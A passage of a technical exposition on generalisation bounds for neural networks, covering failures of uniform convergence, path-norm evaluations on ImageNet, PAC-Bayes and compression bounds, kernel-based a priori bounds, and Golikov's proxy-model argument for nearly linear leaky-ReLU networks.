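The growth persisted when Nagarajan and Kolter changed the loss or the margin. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, has no minimum at finite weights once the network fits the data, and this might have caused the norms to grow. The squared error does have such a minimum, but the distance from the starting point still grew as m^0.35 when they trained with it. When they replaced the margin of 10 with the median margin on the training set, the bounds still grew as m^0.48, and the margin risk on the training set was already one half.

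### Cases where uniform convergence fails

The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues left open the possibility that uniform bounds might work if the class were restricted to the functions that the algorithm produces on the given distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which this restriction does not help, even though the classifier is linear.

In their example, a few input coordinates carry a signal and D further coordinates carry noise, with D much larger than the number of training examples, m. The signal part of an input with label y is 2yu, for a fixed vector u of length 1/√m. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/D per coordinate, so the noise vector has length about √32. The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which sets the signal weights to 2mu and the noise weights to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each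 multiplied by its label.

On a new input, the signal contributes 2mu·2yu = 4y to the score. The new noise vector is nearly at right angles to all the training noise vectors, so its contribution is close to zero if D is large enough. At D = 1,000m, this contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training input, the weights also contain a copy of the input's noise vector, which adds about 32y to the score, so the training margins are around 36.

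If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the noise contributes −32y, the total becomes about −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet this reversed sample is just as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform bound must hold for every function in the class on all samples outside an excluded set, which has probability at most δ and is the same for all functions. If δ is at most 1/4, then with probability at least 1/2, neither a sample nor its reversal is excluded. At least one such sample produces a classifier with a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed sample. Any bound on the absolute difference between the two errors must therefore be close to 1, even though the class contains only good classifiers.

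The linear bound of the previous section illustrates the problem. The weight vector has length 6√m, the inputs have length about √32, and the margin γ is 36, so the complexity term (2/γ)·MB/√m is about 1.9 for every m.

The second case is a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. Its 1,000-dimensional inputs lie on two spheres centred at the origin, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.1. The researchers trained the network on m points, with m between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new points follow the same distribution as the old ones, but the trained network misclassified all of them. Near each training point, its decision boundary bulges outwards far enough to enclose both spheres. This result is experimental, whereas the linear case has a proof.

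The argument applies to bounds on the difference between training and true error in both directions, and the reversed sample produces a difference in the harmless direction, with a training error far above the true error. A one-sided bound could escape the argument, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no standard technique that yields one. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, as does Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). The linear counterexample needs far more noise coordinates than training examples, so it does not cover a nearly linear network with few inputs. For a linear predictor on d = 49 pixels with m = 60,000 images, a uniform bound is of order √(d/m), about 0.03 before constants and logarithms.

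### Path-norms on ImageNet

Until 2023, the path-norm theorems did not cover the networks used in practice. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the definition to networks with biases, max-pooling (units that pass on the largest of several values) and skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. It also proved a bound in which depth appears explicitly only as a square root, and which recovers or improves on the sharpest earlier bounds of its type.

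The extension made it possible to evaluate the bound on ResNets, a family of image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers, trained on 1,268,355 ImageNet images. The factor multiplying the path-norm is small. For the 18-layer ResNet it is 0.088, or 0.060 with a sharper analysis of the pooling layers, and using the cross-entropy loss multiplies this by √2. The actual generalisation gap in cross-entropy is of order 1, so the bound would be informative if the path-norm were at most about 10.

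The path-norm of the standard pretrained 18-layer network is 1.3 × 10^30. For the deeper networks, it exceeds the largest number the 32-bit floating-point format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38. No choice of margin makes the bound on the classification error informative.

Gonon and colleagues also pruned the 18-layer network, repeatedly deleting its smallest weights and retraining. Each round reduced the path-norm by a factor of about three to ten, and after 19 rounds it was about 10^17. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the full one. Good accuracy therefore does not require a path-norm of 10^30, but even the smallest value is some sixteen orders of magnitude too large.

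The number is so large because the path-norm adds up all paths in absolute value, as though some input could use every path at once. In a ReLU network, any given input activates only some of the paths, and positive and negative paths partly cancel. Gonon and colleagues suggest that a better bound would average the slopes of the function over the regions where inputs fall. They also measured other path-norms. The square root of the sum of squared path products was only about 250 for the same network, but no theorem so far gives a comparable guarantee based on it.

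### Measuring from the starting point

These evaluations date from 2017 to 2023, and results for deep networks have changed little since. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) still describes norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins", and notes that they improve when the weights stay near their initial values. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds that these bounds can be larger for networks that generalise better. Some recent work combines the rescaling symmetry behind the path-norm with other methods. For instance, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses it to tighten PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights.

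For networks with one hidden layer there has been more progress. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path-norm with the distance from the starting point. Let wⱼ be the vector of incoming weights of hidden unit j after training, wⱼ(0) the same vector before training, and vⱼ the trained output weight. Their measure is

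Q = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ(0)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. A unit counts only to the extent that it has moved and that the output uses it. The output weights have no starting point subtracted, because in practice their norm and their distance from initialisation are nearly the same.

The subtraction can make a large difference. Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme, usually sets the variance of each weight to 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. Each wⱼ(0) then has length of about √2, and the output weights have an average absolute value of about 1.13/√n. Before training, the ordinary path-norm in the same units, Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖, is therefore about 1.6√n, which is 13 for 64 units and 817 for 262,144 units, while Q is zero in both cases.

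Q is never larger than the product of ‖W₂‖ and the Frobenius norm of W₁ − W₁(0), which appears in earlier bounds of this kind. When all output weights equal 1/√n, Q is smaller than the product by a factor of √n if only one unit moves, and equal to it if all units move equally far. The advantage of Q therefore depends on whether training moves some units much more than others, or mostly moves units with small output weights.

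### Units that stay near and units that move far

Since peeling does not work with a cap on the distance from a non-zero starting point, Lei and Xie split the score into two parts:

Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ(0)·x) + Σⱼ vⱼ [ φ(wⱼ·x) − φ(wⱼ(0)·x) ].

The left-hand sum keeps the hidden units at their initial weights, so it is a linear predictor on n fixed features. Its complexity follows from the random-walk calculation for linear predictors. The right-hand sum contains the changes due to training, and its units fall into two groups depending on whether they moved more than some distance a.

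If the inputs have length 1, the units that moved by at most a together contribute at most √5 · a · √n · ‖W₂‖ / √m to the complexity. This bound depends on the width n because there may be as many as n such units. But a can be chosen freely, and setting it to the cap on Q divided by ‖W₂‖√n cancels both the width and the output norm. The contribution is then at most √5 times the cap on Q, divided by √m.

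For units that moved further than a, Lei and Xie divide each unit's change by the distance it moved and multiply |vⱼ| by the same distance. The factors |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ(0)‖ add up to at most Q, so it is enough to find the single unit whose normalised change best matches the random signs. They sort the possible distances into bands, from a to 2a, from 2a to 4a and so on. Within one band the distance varies by a factor of at most 2, and the normalised change is hardly more complex than a linear predictor. Taking the best match over n units and all the bands introduces a factor of about √(ln n). The cut at a is necessary because there would otherwise be infinitely many bands approaching zero.

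For two classes, an activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and a margin of 1, the result is that the gap in the continuous margin risk is at most

2(‖W₂‖ + 1) · F/√m + 2(Q + 1) · (2 + √5 + c·s)/√m + a term in δ.

F² is the sum of the squares of the hidden units' initial outputs, averaged over the training inputs. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the inputs point in a common direction. The factor c contains the logarithm of the width. For norms of moderate size, it rises only from about 8 at 64 units to about 12 at 262,144. Adding 1 to each norm accounts for not fixing the caps in advance.

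The proof uses only the Lipschitz constant of the activation, so it covers the leaky ReLU, which Magen and Shamir's theorem does not. Lei and Xie credit Daniely and Granot with an earlier bound that also needs no smoothness, but no one can compute it because its constants are too hard to track. But the new bound does not get smaller as the activation gets closer to linear. Its movement term is the same for every ε, and F is about √2 times as large for a linear network as for a ReLU network, because a ReLU unit outputs zero for about half of the inputs.

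Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for the ReLU. Suppose the first layer may move by at most R in Frobenius norm, the output row has length at most S, and the shortest initial weight vector has length r, with r no larger than R. For inputs of length 1, the complexity is at least

S·(R − r)/(4√2·√m) + S·F/(2√2·√m).

One part of the proof puts all the output weight on the unit with the shortest initial weight vector. That unit's weight vector can then be any vector of length up to R − r. Since z = φ(z) − φ(−z), a single ReLU is at least half as complex as a linear predictor. The other part of the proof varies only the output weights.

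The upper and lower bounds have the same form, because the largest possible value of Q under these caps is R·S. They differ by a factor that is logarithmic in the width according to the paper's text, but constant according to its abstract. The match holds for the class with Frobenius caps as a whole. It does not show that the bound is tight for a network whose Q is much smaller than R·S, and it gives no information about the gap of the particular function that training finds.

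### Two classes, up to 262,144 hidden units

Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks on two tasks. The first was to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, using 13,007 MNIST images (6,742 ones and 6,265 sevens) enlarged to 32×32 pixels. The second was to tell aeroplanes from cars, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They scaled every input to length 1. They varied the width from 2^6 to 2^18 for the digits and from 2^6 to 2^17 for the photographs, with five random starts. The widest network has about 268 million first-layer weights, more than 20,000 for each training image.

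With all constants included, their bound was below 1 at every width on both tasks. They also computed seven earlier bounds and one based on the ordinary path-norm for the same networks, and none of these stayed below 1 throughout. They even favoured Magen and Shamir's bound by leaving out its smoothness constant, which is infinite for the ReLU. This is a real advance on the evaluations of 2017 to 2023, in which making a network wider or training it normally was enough to raise a norm-based bound above 1.

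This value bounds only the gap, so a guarantee for new images must also include the continuous margin risk on the training set. Because both tasks are balanced or nearly balanced, a value between 1/2 and 1 passes Dziugaite and Roy's test but fails Golikov's stricter one.

For 13,007 images, the part of the movement term that contains 2 + √5 is 0.074·(Q + 1). To keep the whole bound below 1, Q must therefore be less than about 12, and to keep it below 1/2, less than about 6. The actual limits are lower, because these ignore all the other terms.

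The bound may also depend on width through F. Lei and Xie state that under Kaiming initialisation the corresponding quantity does not increase with the width. This is true if the initial first-layer weights have variance 2/n. The more common version uses variance 2/d, which makes F about √(n/d). With d = 1,024 and output weights at their initial size, the term with F contributes 0.01 at 64 units but 0.68 at 262,144. The larger value is below 1, in line with the reported result, but it is already above 1/2 before training.

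Lei and Xie also trained their networks only lightly, stopping when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs for the digits and 50 for the photographs. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256. Nagarajan and Kolter trained until 99% of the examples had a margin of 10, and found that the weights move further from their initial values when batches are small and samples are large. Lei and Xie varied the width but not the sample size m, so their experiments do not show whether the new bound falls as quickly as the error does when m grows. Nagarajan and Kolter had found that an earlier bound, based on the distance from initialisation, barely fell with m for a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units.

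Lei and Xie leave the extension to deeper networks for future work. In deeper networks, changing one layer alters the inputs of every layer above it, and the split into a frozen part and a sum over units no longer applies directly.

Their bound, too, can be computed only after training, because Q depends on how far gradient descent moves each unit and on the unit's final output weight. Predicting Q before training would require a theorem about the trained weights, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* describes the norms of those weights as "analytically inaccessible" at present.

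## Which bounds can be computed before training

A norm-based bound depends on the norms of the trained weights. To compute it before training, we must either constrain the weights during training or prove how far training can move them.

Limiting the layer norms can be enough if the data are easy. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network of any width is trained on m = 60,000 inputs of length at most 1, and the training algorithm shrinks a layer whenever its Frobenius norm exceeds √2. For a margin of γ = 0.1, the peeling argument bounds the gap by about 0.35, and we can compute this value before training. The capped network can still copy any linear predictor whose weight vector w has length 1, using two hidden units with incoming weights w and −w and outgoing weights 1 and −1. So if such a predictor classifies the training data with margin 0.1, some capped network has a margin risk of zero.

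On harder data the limits hinder learning, as they did when Dziugaite and Roy penalised the path-norm. Ordinary gradient descent imposes no limits, so a width-independent formula gives an a priori bound only if someone also shows how far gradient descent moves the weights. Most non-vacuous bounds for neural networks avoid this problem because they are computed from the trained network.

### Adding noise to the trained weights

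The best-known examples are PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a network that draws its weights at random for every prediction. Let P be a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before anyone sees the data, and let Q be another, which may depend on the data. Write R(Q) and R̂(Q) for the average true error and average training error of networks drawn from Q. In a simplified form, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that, for all Q at once,

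R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) ) / 2(m − 1) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over Q of the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. It replaces the ln M in the finite-class bound. If P spreads its probability evenly over M functions and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is ln M. If P is Gaussian and Q allows only one setting of the weights, the divergence is infinite, so Q must add noise to the weights. The method gives good bounds when the weights tolerate a lot of noise before the training error rises.

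Dziugaite and Roy centred P on the random initial weights, so that only movement away from them adds to the divergence. They first trained ReLU networks in the usual way on their two-class version of MNIST. They then ran another 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound to adjust the centre of Q and a separate noise level for each weight. The table shows the results.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Divergence | Bound on the error | Test error of the noisy network |
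|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
| One of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 0.035 |
| Two of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.170 | 0.034 |
| Two of 600 units | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.186 | 0.033 |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 0.032 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 1.352 | 0.503 |

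The bounds for true labels use a sharper form of the inequality; the simplified form would give about 0.24 for the first network. For random labels, the value is only the square-root term.

All the bounds for true labels are far below 1/2, so they also meet Golikov's stricter criterion. They grow slowly with the width. With two hidden layers, quadrupling the width gives seven times as many weights and raises the bound from 0.170 to 0.223. With random labels, the divergence is 39 times as large and the bound is vacuous.

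Computing the bound requires the trained weights, the optimised noise levels and the training error of the noisy network, which Dziugaite and Roy estimated from 150,000 random draws. The bound covers only the noisy network, not the original 600-unit network, which is more accurate, with a test error of 0.018.

### Compressing the trained network

A second method measures how briefly one can describe the trained network. Fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and allow a network with a k-bit description a failure probability of δ/2^k. For such a code these probabilities add up to at most δ, so the union bound gives

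R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( ( k ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2m ).

With 60,000 images, this value is below 1/2 if the description is shorter than about 43,000 bits. For the network with 3,200 weights on 7×7 images, this limit is 13.5 bits per weight. With the 1,268,355 training images of ImageNet, the bound is below 1 if the description is shorter than about 457 kilobytes.

In 2019 Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on ImageNet. Their bound applies only to the compressed network and depends on its size and training error. It may also grow with width, since a wider network has more weights to describe. Golikov points out that nobody can predict the compressed size before training, and that there is no solid explanation of why trained networks compress so well.

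### Bounds for the network itself

In 2022, Biggs and Guedj removed the need for noise or compression. According to Golikov, theirs was the first non-vacuous bound for the unmodified trained network. It covers networks with one hidden layer, and it is not obvious how to extend it to deeper ones. It requires the norms of the trained weights or their distances from their initial values, and it may grow with the width. One version also needs held-out data. Lei and Xie's 2026 successor covers the same kind of network and also needs the trained weights.

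In 2023, Galanti and colleagues proposed a bound for deep networks based on effective depth. The idea is that a well-trained deep network may behave like a shallower one and so have a smaller capacity than its layers suggest. Computing the bound requires a held-out dataset and a measurement of the effective depth after training. Golikov does not list it among the bounds that may grow with the width, but objects that anyone with held-out data could test the network on that data instead.

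### Predicting how far the weights move

There is one setting in which theory does predict the trained weights. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, consider a two-layer ReLU network with the score

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where the output signs aⱼ = ±1 are random and stay fixed. Gradient descent trains only the vectors wⱼ, on the squared error, and all inputs have length 1.

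If the width n is very large, each unit needs to move only a tiny distance, because many units share the work. Few of them then switch between active and inactive on any training input, so the scores respond almost linearly to changes in the weights. Let Z be a matrix with one column for each training example, which holds the derivatives of that example's score with respect to all the first-layer weights at the start. The m×m matrix H = ZᵀZ contains the inner products of these columns. As the width grows, its entries approach

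Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ · ( π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ) ) / 2π,

which depend only on the inputs. H is a kernel matrix, a table of similarities between examples.

We can now work out where training ends. Every gradient step adds some combination of the columns of Z to the weights. If the initial scores are close to zero, the total change must be the combination that fits the labels y exactly, and that is ZH⁻¹y, because ZᵀZH⁻¹y = y. Its squared length is yᵀH⁻¹y, so this expression predicts how far the weights move. The class of networks within a distance D of the starting point has a Rademacher complexity of about D/√(2m). Doubling this and inserting the predicted distance gives the main term of the bound:

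√( 2·yᵀH⁻¹y / m ).

The theorem adds a term of order √( ln(m/(λ₀δ)) / m ), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. Since training drives the training error to zero, the theorem bounds the true error itself.

Unlike the product of layer norms, the main term needs no trained weights. It does need the training labels, which make it sensitive to whether there is anything to learn. In terms of the eigenvectors vᵢ of H and their eigenvalues λᵢ,

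yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)² / λᵢ.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that true labels lie mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which keeps the sum small, while random labels spread evenly over all the eigenvectors. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so the eigenvalues average 1/2 and their reciprocals average at least 2. For random labels, the expression under the square root is therefore at least 4 on average, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

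The main term can be small when the labels have a simple structure. Arora and colleagues prove that if y = β·x for a fixed vector β, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3‖β‖. With ‖β‖ = 10 and m = 60,000, the main term is at most 0.17. They also trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on 10,000 images from two classes, replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. As that share grew, the main term closely tracked the rise in test error.

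Those networks are much narrower than the theory requires. The convergence theorem behind the result requires a width of order m⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³), where κ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. For 10,000 images, m⁶ alone is 10²⁴, and the other factors increase the requirement. The generalisation theorem requires a width above an unspecified polynomial in m, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ, and the constant in the additional error term is also unspecified. Nobody can therefore use the formula to certify a network of a given width, even though the width does not appear in it.

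The smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive as long as no two training inputs are parallel. But *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong assumption, since λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. The width requirement therefore rises even faster than m⁶.

### Following the training path

When the network is not this wide, the derivatives change during training, so a fixed matrix H no longer describes how it learns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, replace H with a kernel that depends on the path the weights take. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of vanishing step size. At each moment, training on one example changes the loss on another in proportion to the inner product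 of the two loss gradients. The loss path kernel is the integral of these inner products over the whole run. The final loss on any example equals its initial loss minus its average kernel value with the training examples.

The main term of the resulting bound on the gap is

Γ = (2/m) · √D · √( G₁ + … + G_m ),

where D is the drop in the average training loss and Gᵢ is the squared length of the loss gradient on example i, integrated over the training time. A network that learns quickly, with gradients that soon become small, gets a small Γ.

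The usual bound for kernel methods does not apply directly because the kernel depends on the training set. Chen and colleagues show that replacing one training example changes the weights only slightly, so different samples lead to similar kernels. For non-convex losses, as with neural networks, their bound on this change can grow exponentially with training time. The full bound has two terms besides Γ. One is 3√( ln(4m/δ) / 2m ), which is about 0.13 for 4,000 examples and δ = 0.01. The other is of order √(T/m), with unstated constants, for a long training time T, so it does not shrink with more data if T grows in proportion to m.

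Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden units on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. Γ tracked the generalisation gap well, rose with the share of random labels, and was far smaller than the norm-based bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which was 12,557.3. But Γ alone is not a guarantee, and computing it requires the gradients along the actual training path, so the network has to be trained first. The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights. The leaky ReLU violates this assumption because it has a kink, but this experiment used Softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

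In very wide networks, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix stay close to their initial values, so one could compute a bound without training. If the eigenvalues stay between λ_min and λ_max, the initial scores are near zero and the labels are ±1, Chen and colleagues' estimate for Γ approaches √(2λ_max/λ_min) as training continues. This limit is at least 1.41 for any data, so the bound computed without trained weights is vacuous for a fully trained network. It can be small only if training stops early.

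An earlier attempt to bound the set of networks that gradient descent can reach has similar requirements. In *Optimization dependent generalization bound for ReLU networks*, Rácz, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) consider how strongly a small change in the input alters the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. They assume limits on this sensitivity along the training path and on the accumulated size of the training steps. The sensitivity correlated with the generalisation gap in their experiments, but they have no theoretical guarantee of how large the sensitivity will be. They describe the bound as not tight. One of its terms, proportional to the largest initial score, does not fall with the sample size.

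Li and colleagues take a different route and ask only how the error scales. They assume that the derivatives of the score at initialisation already separate the two classes. This means that some direction of length 1 in weight space has an inner product of at least τ with every training example's derivatives, multiplied by its label. One can check this before training. For a ReLU network with h hidden layers, they then prove that the true loss, averaged over the steps of gradient descent, is of order

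h⁶ / (mτ²),

up to logarithms. At this rate, halving the loss takes only twice as much data. An earlier result with the same dependence on m covered only smooth activations and grew exponentially with depth.

The theorem requires a width of order m³h¹⁶d/τ⁸, again up to logarithmic factors. For one hidden layer, 49 inputs and 60,000 examples, m³d alone is about 10¹⁶. In the NeurIPS proceedings, Li and colleagues state a milder condition, in which the width grows only with powers of ln m. That claim no longer appears in the version with the factor m³.

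To test the rate, Li and colleagues trained networks with 128 hidden units on artificial data in which the label depends only on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero. For this data, 1/τ is at most of order d, and the theory predicts an error of order d²/m. The measured test error was about 0.15·d²/m, which supports the predicted scaling. The theorem does not give the constant 0.15, so it provides no numerical guarantee even when τ is known.

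### The claim to be first

Golikov describes the bound for nearly linear networks as the first non-vacuous a priori bound for neural networks, to the best of the author's knowledge. Taken literally, this is too strong, because simple counting already gives such bounds for small networks. On 7×7 images, a two-layer network with ten hidden units has 500 weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the finite-class bound limits the generalisation gap to 0.30 for any activation, including the ReLU. This guarantees a lower test error than random guessing when the training error is below about 20%.

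Even for the network with 64 hidden units, we can compute a counting bound of 0.38 before training if we round each weight to 8 bits and use the rounded network for all predictions. But the counting bound always grows with width, and with 8-bit weights it passes 1/2 at 109 hidden units. Golikov's bound does not grow with width. For the networks of Dziugaite and Roy, which were trained on 55,000 images, the best known upper limits on the VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity, range from 26 million to 187 million.

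The kernel measure is the more serious alternative to Golikov's bound. Golikov names the classical uniform bounds as the only known a priori ones, yet a few paragraphs later discusses Arora and colleagues as the closest work in method. Arora and colleagues had explicitly presented their measure as computable without training a network. It goes further than Golikov's result in predicting the error itself, whereas Golikov's guarantee still includes the trained network's margin risk on the training set. It also covers ordinary ReLU networks trained to convergence. However, it has no stated constant, and real networks could not meet its width requirement.

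The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Golikov's bound appears to be the first a priori bound that has every constant stated, is non-vacuous at any width, and sets no limits on the norms during training. But the activation must be almost linear, and training must stop early.

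## Replacing the trained network by one with few free parameters

Golikov's proof compares the trained network with a proxy model instead of using the trained weights. The proxy is a function that gives nearly the same scores but depends on the training set only through a few dozen numbers. A counting argument bounds the proxy's generalisation gap, and a separate argument bounds the distance between the network and the proxy.

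### The setting

The theorem covers fully connected leaky-ReLU networks of any depth L and width n, with a single score as output and no biases (constants added to the units' values). Every input has length at most 1, and the initial weights do not depend on the data. Gradient flow trains all the layers for a time t on the squared error

(1/2m) Σᵢ ( yᵢ − f(x̃ᵢ) )²,

where x̃ᵢ is a whitened version of the input xᵢ. Let Ĉ be the d×d matrix that holds, for each pair of input coordinates, the average of their product over the training set. Whitening multiplies every input by Ĉ^(−1/2). Afterwards the average product is 0 for two different coordinates and 1 for a coordinate with itself. Neighbouring pixels in an image usually have similar brightness, so whitening shrinks what they have in common and enlarges the differences between them.

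This form of whitening works only if the training inputs span all d directions, so m must be at least d. A training set of 60,000 images with 49 pixels each easily meets this size requirement. Golikov notes that the full 28×28 images do not appear to span all directions. A single pixel that is black in every training image is enough to prevent them from doing so.

New images need the same treatment before the network can classify them. For them, the theorem uses C, the matrix of average products over the whole distribution, and treats it as known.

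### From the network to its proxy

Let f be the trained network and g any other function. The margin risks give us a starting point:

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + [ R^C_γ(f) − R̂^C_γ(f) ].

The continuous margin risk is 1/γ-Lipschitz in the score, so replacing f(x) with g(x) changes the charge for one example by at most |f(x) − g(x)|/γ. Averaging over the distribution and over the training set gives two inequalities:

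R^C_γ(f) ≤ R^C_γ(g) + (1/γ) · E|f(x) − g(x)|,

R̂^C_γ(f) ≥ R̂^C_γ(g) − (1/γ) · (1/m) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|.

Substituting both into the starting point yields the decomposition

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + [ R^C_γ(g) − R̂^C_γ(g) ] + (1/γ) · ( E|f(x) − g(x)| + (1/m) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ).

The true error of the network is at most its margin risk on the training set, plus the gap of the proxy, plus the average distances between the scores of the network and the proxy on the training set and on new data, each divided by γ. If both average distances are 0.002 and γ is 0.05, they add 0.08 to the bound.

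The proxy g must also be a good classifier, even though only its gap appears in the formula. R̂_γ(f) is at least R̂^C_γ(f), to which the second inequality applies. If we insert the resulting lower bound into the decomposition, the training terms cancel, and the right-hand side is at least R^C_γ(g), which is at least R(g). The bound on the network's error is therefore never lower than the true error of its proxy. Golikov considers this the biggest conceptual disadvantage of the approach.

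Earlier work also bounded the generalisation gap of a complicated predictor through a simpler one. In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) write the expected gap of any predictor as the expected gap of a surrogate, plus the expected difference between the predictor's true error and the surrogate's, minus the same difference in training error. The difference in true error is the hard term to bound because it cannot be measured on the training set.

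Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, met this difficulty with image classifiers. Their g is a second network, trained to imitate f while keeping its own norms small. For a small ResNet with an actual gap of about 0.1, standard techniques gave a bound of about 10^15. Imitation lowered the bound by a factor of roughly 10^10 with hardly any change in the outputs, but it was still vacuous. Using uniform convergence to handle the distance on new data brought the complexity of f back into the bound and worsened the rate in m from m^(−1/2) to m^(−1/4). Their better solution estimates the distance on extra inputs, either unlabelled or generated by perturbing the training images, which is possible because the distance involves no labels. But both networks must already exist, so the bound is a posteriori. Golikov instead proves a limit on the distance that holds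 at every input and that one can compute before training.

### Two proxies

The first-order proxy g₁ is a leaky-ReLU network with the weights of a trained linear network. That linear network is the original network without its activations, trained from the same initial weights, on the same data and for the same time. Only the proof uses g₁, so nobody has to train the linear network.

The nonlinearity ε affects the trained network by bending the activation and by changing the weights that training produces. The proxy g₁ reproduces the bend exactly and misses only the change in the weights, so its distance from f shrinks in proportion to ε.

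The second-order proxy g₂ adds a linear correction:

g₂(x) = g₁(x) + u·x, with u = (1/m) Σᵢ ( f(x̃ᵢ) − g₁(x̃ᵢ) ) · x̃ᵢ.

The vector u is the least-squares fit to the differences between f and g₁ on the training inputs. A linear function can remove most of the error because f − g₁ is nearly linear. The weights of f and g₁ differ by an amount of order ε. In a linear network, any change in the weights changes the score by a linear function of x. In a leaky-ReLU network, the change also has a nonlinear part, which is smaller by a factor of ε. So f − g₁ is a linear function of size ε plus a remainder of size ε². Since the training inputs span all directions, the fit recovers the linear part up to an error of order ε².

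A network with one input, one hidden unit and positive weights w and v illustrates this. Half of the inputs are +1, half are −1, and the label equals the input. Training the linear network gives vw = 1. With ε = 0.1, these weights give g₁ the scores 1 and −0.9. Training the leaky-ReLU network raises vw to about 1.0497, which compensates for its weaker response to negative inputs and gives the scores 1.0497 and −0.9448. g₁ is therefore off by 0.0497 on one input and 0.0448 on the other. The fitted correction is 0.0472·x, which leaves g₂ off by 0.0025 on each. Reducing ε tenfold to 0.01 reduces the error of g₁ about tenfold, to 0.005, and that of g₂ about a hundredfold, to 0.000025.

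The construction of g₂ also works for layers that are not fully connected. Golikov requires the network to be linear in x at ε = 0 for any weights, and the scores and trained weights to vary smoothly enough with ε. Convolutional networks meet these conditions if their only nonlinearity is the leaky ReLU, but transformers do not, because attention multiplies functions of the input together even without an activation function. For convolutional networks, d would be the number of colour channels, at most 3, and the proxy's gap would be tiny. But the linear network behind the proxy would only average each colour over the image and combine the averages. The proxy would therefore probably classify badly, and the error bound cannot be lower than the proxy's error.

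### Counting the proxies

A linear network computes w·x̃, where w = W_L⋯W₁ is the product of its layers. If we expand the squared error, the average of yᵢ² is 1 because the labels are ±1, and the average of (w·x̃ᵢ)² is ‖w‖² because the data are whitened. The training objective becomes

½ − w·b + ½‖w‖², with b = (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢx̃ᵢ.

This formula depends on the data only through the vector b, which contains the correlation of the label with each of the d whitened coordinates. Two training sets with the same b therefore give the same objective, and gradient flow from the same starting point follows the same path through weight space, however many layers and units the network has. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the equations for this path in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. In general, the equations contain the correlations among the inputs as well as those between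 inputs and outputs, but whitening turns the input correlations into a constant.

Once the initial weights and the time t are fixed, d numbers thus determine the trained linear network and therefore g₁. The proxy g₂ needs another d numbers for the vector u, which depends on the data through the trained leaky-ReLU network and has no known explicit formula. The count only requires u to be one of a limited number of vectors, so it does not need a formula.

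If each number takes p bits, there are at most 2^(pd) versions of g₁ and 2^(2pd) versions of g₂. The finite-class bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R^C_γ(g) − R̂^C_γ(g) ≤ √( (κpd·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where κ is 1 for g₁ and 2 for g₂. For 7×7 images and 32-bit numbers, g₂ takes 3,136 bits. The 64-unit network itself takes 102,400 bits, which is why direct counting gave a bound of 0.77. A network with 262,144 hidden units has about 13 million weights, but its proxy still takes 3,136 bits.

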